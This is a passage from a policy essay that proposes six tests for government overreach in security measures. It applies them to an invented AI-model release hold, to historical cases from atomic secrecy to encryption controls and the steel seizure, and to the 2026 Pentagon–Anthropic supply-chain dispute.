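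The same government can neglect serious AI risks and overreach against a particular company. EFF accused the Trump administration of cutting back rules on serious AI threats while repeatedly singling out Anthropic for harsh treatment. These failures do not offset each other, so looser rules for the whole industry would not remedy the treatment of Anthropic.

### Why failing one test is enough

The six tests could work as a scorecard, on which a measure with five passes would look acceptable. The case for treating a single failure as decisive runs as follows:

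1. A government that uses coercive power against someone owes that person a justification.
2. A complete security justification makes six claims: the law permits the measure, the threat is real, officials are acting because of it, the response is proportionate, it applies equally to everyone who poses the same risk, and someone independent can check all of this.
3. None of these claims can make up for the absence of another.
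4. A measure that fails one test therefore lacks a complete justification.
5. Coercion without a complete justification is overreach.

The first premise covers only coercion, not an ordinary decision to stop buying a product. Even the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled against the Pentagon, accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. It is easy to defend for the first two tests, since officials need legal authority however grave the threat, and the threat must be real even when a statute authorises the measure. The Bank Mellat decision supports it for equal treatment. It is harder to defend for the sixth test, because a measure could be lawful, honest and well designed even if officials never explained it. But without reasons or review, nobody outside the government can tell whether the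 measure passes the other five tests. A failure of the sixth test is also easier to repair, since officials can give their reasons late but cannot supply a missing statute themselves.

The Venice Commission is more flexible about its own checklist, which it calls a holistic guide rather than a set of requirements that apply in all circumstances. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist of the Venice Commission* likewise warns against treating it as a test with right and wrong answers. However, the checklist assesses a country's whole legal system, in which a strong court may compensate for a weak parliament, and the system's overall strength is little help to a company facing one unlawful order.

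The Commission's caution is still useful for minor defects. American courts disregard an agency's procedural error if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure used or the decision reached. A notice that arrives an hour late would not turn a sound measure into overreach. The right response also depends on the failure. A missing explanation may require only a letter, while retaliation against a critic should end the measure.

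### Secrecy, emergencies and expertise

Officials may be unable to explain a decision without revealing an intelligence source or teaching attackers how to use a model. This is a good reason to limit who hears the explanation. A judge or a parliamentary committee can examine secret evidence in private, and the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reports the UK Supreme Court's ruling that it could sit in closed session in the Bank Mellat litigation. This puts a company at a disadvantage because it cannot answer evidence it never sees, but officials can reduce that disadvantage by disclosing whatever is not classified. In the Anthropic case, the government eventually filed its whole administrative record in public, which suggests that the need for secrecy had not prevented it from giving notice.

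Emergencies are a good reason to postpone some of the tests. If the government plans to freeze a terrorist group's money, a warning would give the group time to move it. The statute behind the Bank Mellat order let the order take effect at once but ended it after 28 days unless Parliament approved. Officials can therefore act first and hear objections later, provided they had the legal power and some evidence when they acted. They should also be able to explain why a few days' notice would have done harm. In Bank Mellat's case, the majority saw no significant practical difficulty in consulting the bank first.

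The objection about expertise is the strongest of the three, at least when courts review the government's actions. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's action against Anthropic while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed a contained financial loss to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

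Judges do not need military knowledge to check whether an order followed the law and proper procedure, or to ask why it did not cover a competitor with the same product. In Bank Mellat, the lead judgment for the majority accepted that nuclear proliferation was "quite serious enough to justify a precautionary approach" and that assessing such risks was a matter for the executive (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, *Supreme Court*, 2013). The majority still rejected the order because of how the Treasury had chosen its target. Even some supporters of the Pentagon accept this role for courts. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Judge Lin's decision but agreed with her that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

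### An invented example: the 14-day hold

Suppose government testers run a new model against a replica of a regional power grid. The model cuts off the electricity in eight of ten trials, and the testers easily get around the developer's safeguards. No earlier model has cut off the electricity in any trial. A statute allows the energy secretary to delay for up to 14 days the release of any model with this ability, whoever developed it. She delays this model's release to give utilities time to repair the flaws it exploited. The developer receives a summary of the results and can challenge the order before a judge with clearance to see the rest.

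This hold passes all six tests. Two weeks' delay may cost the developer a lot of money, but a large blackout could kill people, and no gentler measure appears to work.

Without the statute, the order would be overreach, however frightening the test results are. The secretary could still ask the developer to wait, and a developer that freely agreed would have no complaint. But if she hinted that it would lose government contracts by refusing, she would be using a threat to obtain a delay she has no power to order.

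Now suppose the statute is back in place but the secretary publishes no evidence. If she withholds the technical details from the public and the developer but gives them to the judge, the hold can still pass. If she shows them to nobody outside her department, the hold fails the test of reasons with review, even if the evidence is excellent. If the testers never ran the trials and she has no other evidence, the hold also fails the test of evidence.

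Suppose instead that the order affects only one firm. This is fine if only that firm's model can disable the grid, but it is overreach if a competitor's unreleased model did equally well in the same trials and the secretary let it go ahead. If the competitor's model is already public, the hold may also fail on suitability, since attackers would have another way to do the same damage. If nobody has tested the competitor's model yet, the secretary can reasonably hold the first one while testers examine the second.

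Finally, suppose the statute sets no time limit and the order has no end date. The hold then fails on necessity from the first day, because a renewable 14-day order would protect the grid just as well and would require the secretary to justify each extension. An order that ended when utilities had repaired the flaws could also pass, if someone independent regularly checked their progress.

The original order could also become overreach later. Suppose the testers discovered on the fifth day that their replica used software that real utilities had replaced years ago. The hold would have been an honest mistake until then, but it would become overreach if the secretary kept it in force for the remaining nine days.

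## What earlier technologies and emergencies show

Invented cases make it easy to change one fact at a time, but they have no outcomes to check, so this section looks at five real episodes. In each, the US government feared that private parties would help an enemy or leave the country without something it needed, so it tried to control what they could publish, sell or refuse to do. The fear was reasonable every time, but the measures caused trouble when they were too broad, favoured one company, lasted too long or had no basis in law.

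### Atomic energy

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and Congress wanted to keep it that way. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada broke during the congressional debate and strengthened the case for tight control, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. That August the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission came to own all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and nearly every plant that could produce them, and it had to compensate anyone whose property it took. It could license commercial uses of atomic energy, but only after a report to Congress and a 90-day wait. If a licence might help to create a monopoly, the Commission had to refuse it or attach conditions.

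The Act also created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. An early draft had left basic science unrestricted, but Congress could not find a workable line between the science and its applications. Lawyers describe restricted data as "born classified" because it is secret from the moment anyone, inside or outside government, thinks of it, without an official having to classify it. Quist points out that a private researcher could discover something and then lack the security clearance to possess it.

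Most people complied with the Atomic Energy Commission's requests. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut them and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium at the Commission's request. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) called the government's power over privately generated information constitutionally questionable and dated its most recent use to 2001.

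The Act had clear legal authority, addressed a real threat and applied to everyone. It did less well on proportion, since it restricted information about ordinary power generation almost as tightly as bomb designs. Congress came to the same view and in 1954 passed a new act that opened the field to companies that wanted to build reactors. The new act also required the Commission to release any data that posed no "undue risk", whereas the old standard had required that release have no adverse effect. The rule that information is born classified also does poorly on the test of reasons with review, because nobody makes a decision that could be explained or challenged. The Energy Department partly fixed this in 1998 by requiring the secretary or deputy secretary to decide personally, and in writing, before it classified private work.

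The government only once sued someone who refused to comply. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Energy Department an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and no access to restricted data, so Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether what he had found was ever really a secret. Officials asked the magazine to leave out the technical parts and offered to help rewrite them. The government sued after the editors declined.

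In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from *The Progressive*'s article, since that takes heavy industry and a team of excellent scientists. But he thought the article could save a medium-sized country from some expensive mistakes, and he noted that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a disparity of risk. After offering the two sides a panel of mediators, he banned publication of the technical parts.

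The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much the same information, and the Justice Department dropped its case the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. No higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

The government behaved rather well in this dispute. It relied on a statute, submitted sworn evidence (some of it from Bethe), explained its position to the magazine and asked it to cut parts of the article rather than drop it. The ban failed on suitability, because an order against one magazine cannot protect a secret that other people can work out. Warren's reasoning is also risky as a general rule. He compared how bad the two errors would be but said much less about how likely each was. If the feared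 catastrophe is large enough, that comparison will favour almost any restriction, and people who worry about AI often describe catastrophes at least as large as the one Warren feared.

### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear policy, with good reason. Belfield points out that frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive facilities, and that its supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and they see the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They note that nine states have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group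 is known to have one, but they say only that secrecy may have indirectly helped limit their spread.

Secrecy was only part of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Warren himself stressed that a bomb takes factories and specialists as well as knowledge, and anyone who read Morland's article still had to obtain the plutonium. A trained model, however, is a file, so someone who steals a copy skips the expensive training and needs only enough computers to run it. Chips therefore resemble fissile material fairly closely, but a trained model has no good nuclear equivalent. Even the comparison with chips holds only as long as frontier training needs enormous numbers of them in one place. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling.

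When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government had paid for the atomic bomb and already held most of the secrets, and there was no private nuclear industry to take over. With frontier AI, officials would impose secrecy on companies that developed the technology themselves and already sell it to the public.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies had long relied on reading foreign communications, and in the 1990s they saw that cheap software would soon make this much harder. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, so Americans could use it freely at home but needed a licence to send it abroad. *It Came From Planet Clipper* observed that the export rules probably slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States too. Some companies didn't want to maintain two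 versions of a product, so they sold the one with weaker encryption everywhere. This is one reason to doubt that the controls were aimed only at foreigners.

The government also tried to supply encryption that it could unlock. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones designed by the NSA. Under a system called key escrow, federal agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators who had legal authority for a wiretap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while bypassing the escrow. Few people wanted the product, and foreign buyers had little reason to choose a telephone whose calls Washington could decrypt. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that this commercial objection, more than any concern about privacy, made the policy fail.

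Nobody had to buy a Clipper chip, so it was closer to bad policy than to overreach. The administration's next attempt was more coercive. In late 1996 it offered to let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. A company could refuse, but it would lose foreign sales.

The main legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for the program, his academic paper and his plain-English instructions, but later dropped its claim to the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the next year Judge Marilyn Patel held for the first time that source code is speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's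 *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

A federal appeals panel made up of Fletcher, Bright and Nelson (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that source code is text that programmers write for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program has translated it. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, meaning a rule that forces people to get official permission before they speak. American courts distrust these more than any other limit on speech. The majority found that this one had few safeguards:

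- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the majority considered little better than no limit at all.
- They had 90 days to decide or to refer an application to the president, who had no deadline.
- No court could review the final decision.

The rules also drew odd distinctions, such as requiring a licence to export source code on a floppy disk but not to export the same code in a printed book.

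#### Is a model speech?

Bernstein's case did not settle whether code is speech, although people often cite it as if it did. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in 2000, before the rehearing, and in 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another agreed but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government may regulate what a program does even when the program also expresses ideas.

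Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind an AI model but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. This fits the reasoning in Bernstein's case, because programmers don't write weights for other people to read. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people create with a model. Academic papers about AI would have even stronger protection. To classify one, the government would probably have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. EFF, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, believes that restricting access to models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did, though it accepts that models also raise new questions. Even if EFF is right about access, it could lose an argument about weights. A government that wants to control weights should avoid the procedural faults in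 the encryption rules whether or not weights are speech.

#### What the controls achieved

By 2000 the government had largely given up restricting encryption exports. Good encryption was available abroad, American companies were losing sales, and online shopping needed secure connections. The intelligence agencies had been right that they would lose information to encryption, and police forces still complain about it. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* connects the disputes of the 1990s to the FBI's attempt to make Apple unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption by a few years at most, and they did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the deliberately weak encryption that American companies had once built for export, because software still supported it long after the law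 had stopped requiring it.

Encryption is more like AI than the atomic bomb is, because ordinary people use it and foreign competitors can supply it. But encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that writes exploits can harm other people. AI developers can also keep a model on their own servers, monitor how customers use it and cut off their access, which nobody could do with an encryption program like Snuffle once it was on the internet. Controls are therefore more likely to work on a hosted model, such as the two covered by the June 2026 export-control order, than they were on encryption, but that advantage disappears once a developer publishes the weights.

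### The steel mills

In the spring of 1952, American troops were fighting in Korea and the United Steelworkers were about to go on strike. Steel went into nearly every weapon, and President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops. On 8 April, a few hours before the strike was due, he ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure the next morning to Congress, which took no action.

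Truman had other options besides seizing the steel mills. Under the Taft–Hartley Act, he could have sought an order sending the strikers back to work for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto and unions hated it, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. In fairness to Truman, the union had already delayed the strike for more than three months while a federal board looked for a settlement. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but his lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" and relied on the president's inherent power instead. One of them told the trial judge that courts could not control that power in an emergency, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

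The mills were back in private hands within eight weeks, after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from a statute or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed the seizure. Congress could have authorised it, but in 1947 it had considered giving presidents such a power in labour disputes and had voted it down.

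Justice Robert Jackson, in a separate opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, gave a more flexible account, and lawyers now cite it more often than Black's. He thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done, and he described three situations:

1. Congress has authorised the action, openly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges it faces a heavy burden.
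2. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. This is a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is then at its lowest, and a court can uphold the action only if Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had passed three laws about taking property and Truman had followed none of them. He also rejected the argument that the president could take the mills as commander in chief, writing that the military had no right to seize property without legal support merely because the property was "important or even essential". He suspected that the framers of the Constitution had left out a general emergency power because they knew such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". His main example was Germany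 between the wars, where governments suspended basic rights more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had them suspended for good. He contrasted this with wartime Britain, where ministers had enormous powers but Parliament could take them back.

After the ruling, the steelworkers struck for 53 days. The strike hurt the economy and some arms production but did not cause the national catastrophe the government had predicted. Truman's order therefore failed the first test, but it passed most of the others. He had a real worry and an honest purpose, treated the big steel companies alike, gave his reasons in public and obeyed the courts, so the order is a good example of overreach without bad faith.

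This case applies to AI more directly than the others because its reasoning concerns presidential power and has little to do with steel. An executive order that invites developers to submit models needs no new power. A compulsory licence without a statute would fall into Jackson's second category at best. Congress has not passed the bills that would require testing before release, but that is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than voting a power down, as it did in 1947. Jackson also asked whether the government could take over a private supplier and run it on its own terms because of a lawful disagreement. He had a labour dispute in mind, but his question fits the Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic quite well, although the Pentagon, unlike the president in the steel case, could point to a statute.

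### Radio

Radio was an important new military technology in the 1910s because it let admirals talk to ships at sea. The Radio Act of 1912 allowed the president to close or take over radio stations in wartime, provided the government paid the owners. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Wilson gave the Navy control of the commercial stations it wanted and shut down the amateur ones. Several companies held patents on different parts of a good radio set, so none of them could legally build one alone until the Navy promised to protect its suppliers against patent lawsuits.

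This was a strong measure, but lawful and sensible while the war lasted. It became harder to defend after the armistice, when the Navy kept the stations for more than a year, until early 1920. Its secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to make government control permanent, but a House committee shelved the proposal.

Naval officers then turned to private industry. Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables and had cut Germany's at the start of the war. The largest radio company in the United States, American Marconi, was also British-owned. In the spring of 1919 General Electric was about to sell the Marconi companies its best long-distance transmitter on terms that would have given them a commanding position in long-distance radio. Two officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, urged General Electric to call off the deal and set up an American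 company instead. That October General Electric created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought out American Marconi. RCA's charter limited foreigners to 20% of its shares, and Bullard attended its board meetings on the government's behalf.

Over the next two years, RCA, General Electric, AT&T and Westinghouse agreed to share their radio patents, a step the Navy had also encouraged. Sharing the patents let them build excellent equipment and decide who else could. In 1930 the Justice Department sued them under antitrust law, and two years later General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their stakes in RCA. By then RCA had dominated American radio for more than a decade.

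The Navy's fear about foreign control was reasonable, and it got what it wanted. But no statute directed naval officers to choose a national champion, and they did it through private conversations rather than an open competition, so other American companies had no chance to object. General Electric had no complaint, since it was free to refuse and did very well by agreeing. Its competitors had a grievance, and so, later, did anyone who wanted to make a radio without paying RCA.

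AI resembles radio in how the government could come to favour one company. Officials wanted a dependable domestic supplier of something the armed forces needed, and the quickest way to get one was to help a large existing company. Radio did have two features that AI lacks. Stations that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other, so somebody has to limit their number, and the patents were split among too many owners for anyone to use. Neither would justify favouring one company in AI. The government's later treatment of RCA is also a warning that such arrangements can be slow to reverse, because it took 13 years to undo part of what two officers had arranged in a few months.

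### Influenza research

When Warren was considering the hydrogen bomb article, the Federation of American Scientists warned him that genetic engineering might one day produce discoveries too dangerous to publish. Such discoveries came 32 years later, in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

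Both teams had American government funding and had submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Neither the board nor the health department, which passed on the request, could order this. The journals agreed to wait while the government worked out how to give the missing details to researchers who needed them. In January 2012 about 40 flu scientists announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which they eventually extended to a year.

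The plan to share the details privately failed because nobody could find a practical and lawful way to decide who should have them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, so that countries could watch for the dangerous mutations in wild birds. In March the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the government had arranged the board's meeting to produce that result. Both papers were out by the end of June.

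This was a mild use of state power. The board gave its reasons in public, treated both teams alike and reconsidered when it had new information. The main weakness was a lack of independence, because the agency that ran the process had also paid for the research. The Dutch government was stricter and insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied for one under protest.

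Nuclear physics suggests that voluntary restraint can do more than delay things. In 1940, before the government showed any interest in controlling their work, American physicists agreed to hold back papers on fission. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. An earlier attempt at restraint in 1939 had failed, partly because the leading French team did not join. The 1940 attempt succeeded partly because journals recorded the date they received each paper, so physicists would still get credit for being first.

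AI developers could copy that arrangement for research papers, and a developer that withholds a dangerous model seems to be doing something similar to what the physicists did. But the physicists were a small group who mostly knew each other and feared the same enemy. AI companies compete for customers, and a company that delays a release may lose them to its competitors. The flu scientists also depended on government grants, which made a polite request hard to ignore. Frontier developers need the government's money much less, though some want its contracts.

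### Comparing the cases

The table applies the six tests to the main measures. Where officials only made a request, they needed no legal power to make it.

| Measure | Legal authority | Evidence of a threat | Honest purpose | Proportion | Equal treatment | Reasons with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed until Congress loosened it in 1954 | Passed | Weak |
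| Ban on the *Progressive* article, 1979 | Disputed under the First Amendment | Passed | Passed | Failed once others could publish | Passed | Passed |
| Export licences for encryption, 1990s | Disputed under the First Amendment | Passed | Disputed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Disputed | Passed | Passed |
| Navy control of radio, 1917–20 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed until the war ended | Passed | Passed |
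| Navy's help in creating RCA, 1919 | Request only | Passed | Disputed | Disputed | Failed | Failed |
| Request to withhold H5N1 details, 2011–12 | Request only | Passed | Passed | Disputed | Passed | Mostly passed |

No measure in the table failed for lack of evidence, but the table covers too few cases to show that governments rarely invent threats. The internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War would fail on evidence and on nearly every other criterion.

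### Choosing an analogy to fit the conclusion

A sceptic could say that people decide what they think about AI and then pick a precedent that supports it. There is plenty of evidence for this. Mark and Scher want the government to be able to restrict dangerous AI, so they cite the Atomic Energy Act and stress that Bernstein's case is not binding. EFF opposes the 2026 export controls, so it cites encryption and presents the same case as a victory for free speech. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) predicts that AI will come under state authority because every technology with this much military importance has done so. Encryption is an obvious counterexample, because the state tried to control it and largely gave up.

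History is still useful, and comparing cases that point in different directions is a reasonable defence against picking a favourite. Around 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations studied atomic secrecy and civilian encryption in a single report, when nobody knew how the encryption case would end. Lessons about government conduct, such as whether officials had legal authority, acted honestly, treated competitors alike and accepted review, apply to AI with little change. Whether a control worked depends on the technology, so for those lessons the differences between AI and earlier technologies matter a lot.

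Private companies have funded much of frontier AI. Grogan puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion. A government that did not pay for a technology has a weaker claim to own its secrets, and could have to pay a great deal of compensation for taking them. Private funding therefore makes the 1946 Act a poor model for AI, but it doesn't weaken the lesson of the steel mills, which were also private.

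AI's wide range of uses is another argument against the nuclear model. A hydrogen bomb design has one use, but the same AI model can find a flaw in a hospital's network and summarise a patient's notes. Restricting the whole model therefore burdens many people who pose no danger. Congress loosened its atomic controls within eight years, once companies saw a civilian use for the technology. AI's civilian uses came first, so officials have good reason to start with narrow controls, such as those on a single ability or on certain customers.

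Fast copying by rivals limits what any control can achieve. The hydrogen bomb spread slowly, and as Warren noted, only five countries had it 26 years after the first American test. Grogan exaggerates in arguing that openly available AI models, many of them Chinese, have already caught up with the best commercial ones, but the best open models are only some months behind. A restriction on one American developer will therefore usually bring only a short delay. Warren was right that a delay can be valuable in itself, and a few months may be enough to repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. The case for the restriction then depends on whether anyone is using the time to repair them, and it weakens as competitors catch up.

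## When a customer becomes a punisher

President Truman seized the steel mills because the armed forces needed steel. In 2026 the Pentagon also wanted a private company's product, Anthropic's AI, on terms the Pentagon set. When Anthropic refused, officials first threatened to force it to supply the product, then did nearly the opposite and told the rest of the government and every military contractor to stop dealing with it.

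### Refusing to buy and punishing a seller

A government refuses to buy when it stops spending its own money on a product or tells contractors not to use it in work the government is paying for. Any big customer can do this, and disliking the seller's terms is reason enough. It becomes punishment when the government damages the seller's business with others by using powers that no ordinary customer has, or takes business away because of the seller's opinions.

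A private hospital can drop a software company because the owner wrote an irritating newspaper article, but it cannot stop its cleaning contractor from using the same software for the contractor's own accounts. A government may have that power, and in the United States the First Amendment limits even its freedom to drop a supplier over an article. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which concerned a rubbish collector who had criticised the county that hired him, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that this lenient test applies only while the government is acting as a customer. The government has to meet a stricter standard when it uses its power over the public at large.

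The size of a seller's loss is a poor guide to whether the government is punishing the seller. Cancelling a $200 million contract could hurt a company more than an official insult would, and still be an ordinary purchasing decision.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

Before its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. National security agencies began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic made for them, in March 2025, and in August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer it to all three branches of government. Throughout this period, the contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no record of any official calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the dispute.

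In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI made possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without human supervision.

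The surveillance limit was harder to settle by negotiation than the autonomous weapons limit. An any-lawful-use term leaves the limits to legislators and the government's own lawyers. This is reassuring if the law is up to date, but Amodei complained that it wasn't. The weapons limit depended more on test results, so a better model might eventually have ended the disagreement. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

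On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He said nothing about Claude being insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or might invoke the Defense Production Act instead.

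Judge Lin later said these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The threats are compatible if the worry is reliability, since an army can depend heavily on a supplier it doesn't trust to stay. They are much harder to reconcile if the worry is sabotage, because a buyer who expects a company to tamper with its software would not normally order more of it.

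Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with it. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, until the Pentagon moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

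On 3 March, Hegseth made separate formal findings under the two supply-chain laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The ban on unrelated business

Of all these measures, the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic went furthest beyond what an ordinary customer could do. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer emails from civilian customers. The Pentagon was not a party to that business and had no security interest in it.

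In court, the government described a much narrower policy. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Judge Lin that contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other agencies. It said the Section 3252 designation even allowed them to use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon might forbid that by other means.

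These assurances would have been more helpful from Hegseth, who never withdrew his post. At an early hearing, the government's lawyer would not agree to an order blocking the ban and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Contractors had good reason to be careful, since the Pentagon can decline to renew a contract without explaining why. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Companies have an incentive to overstate such losses, but the government offered no evidence against this estimate.

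Trump's order also applied far beyond military purchasing. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, the State Department and the Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to them. Concern that Claude might fail in battle does not justify making a housing regulator stop using it.

### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. The 2018 act requires challenges to be filed in the D.C. Circuit and bars other courts from reviewing what an agency does under it. Anthropic challenged everything else in California. The two laws' definitions are similar, but several words differ, and the courts' disagreement depends partly on those words.

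| Part of the definition | Section 3252 (the older law) | Section 4713 (the 2018 act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system, from design to maintenance | Covered information technology, from design to retirement |
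| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |

To use Section 3252, the Pentagon had to identify an adversary who might subvert its systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued in the four-page memo behind the designation that Anthropic qualified because its contract terms gave it an "operational veto". The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument, and Lin could point to the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions, which described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

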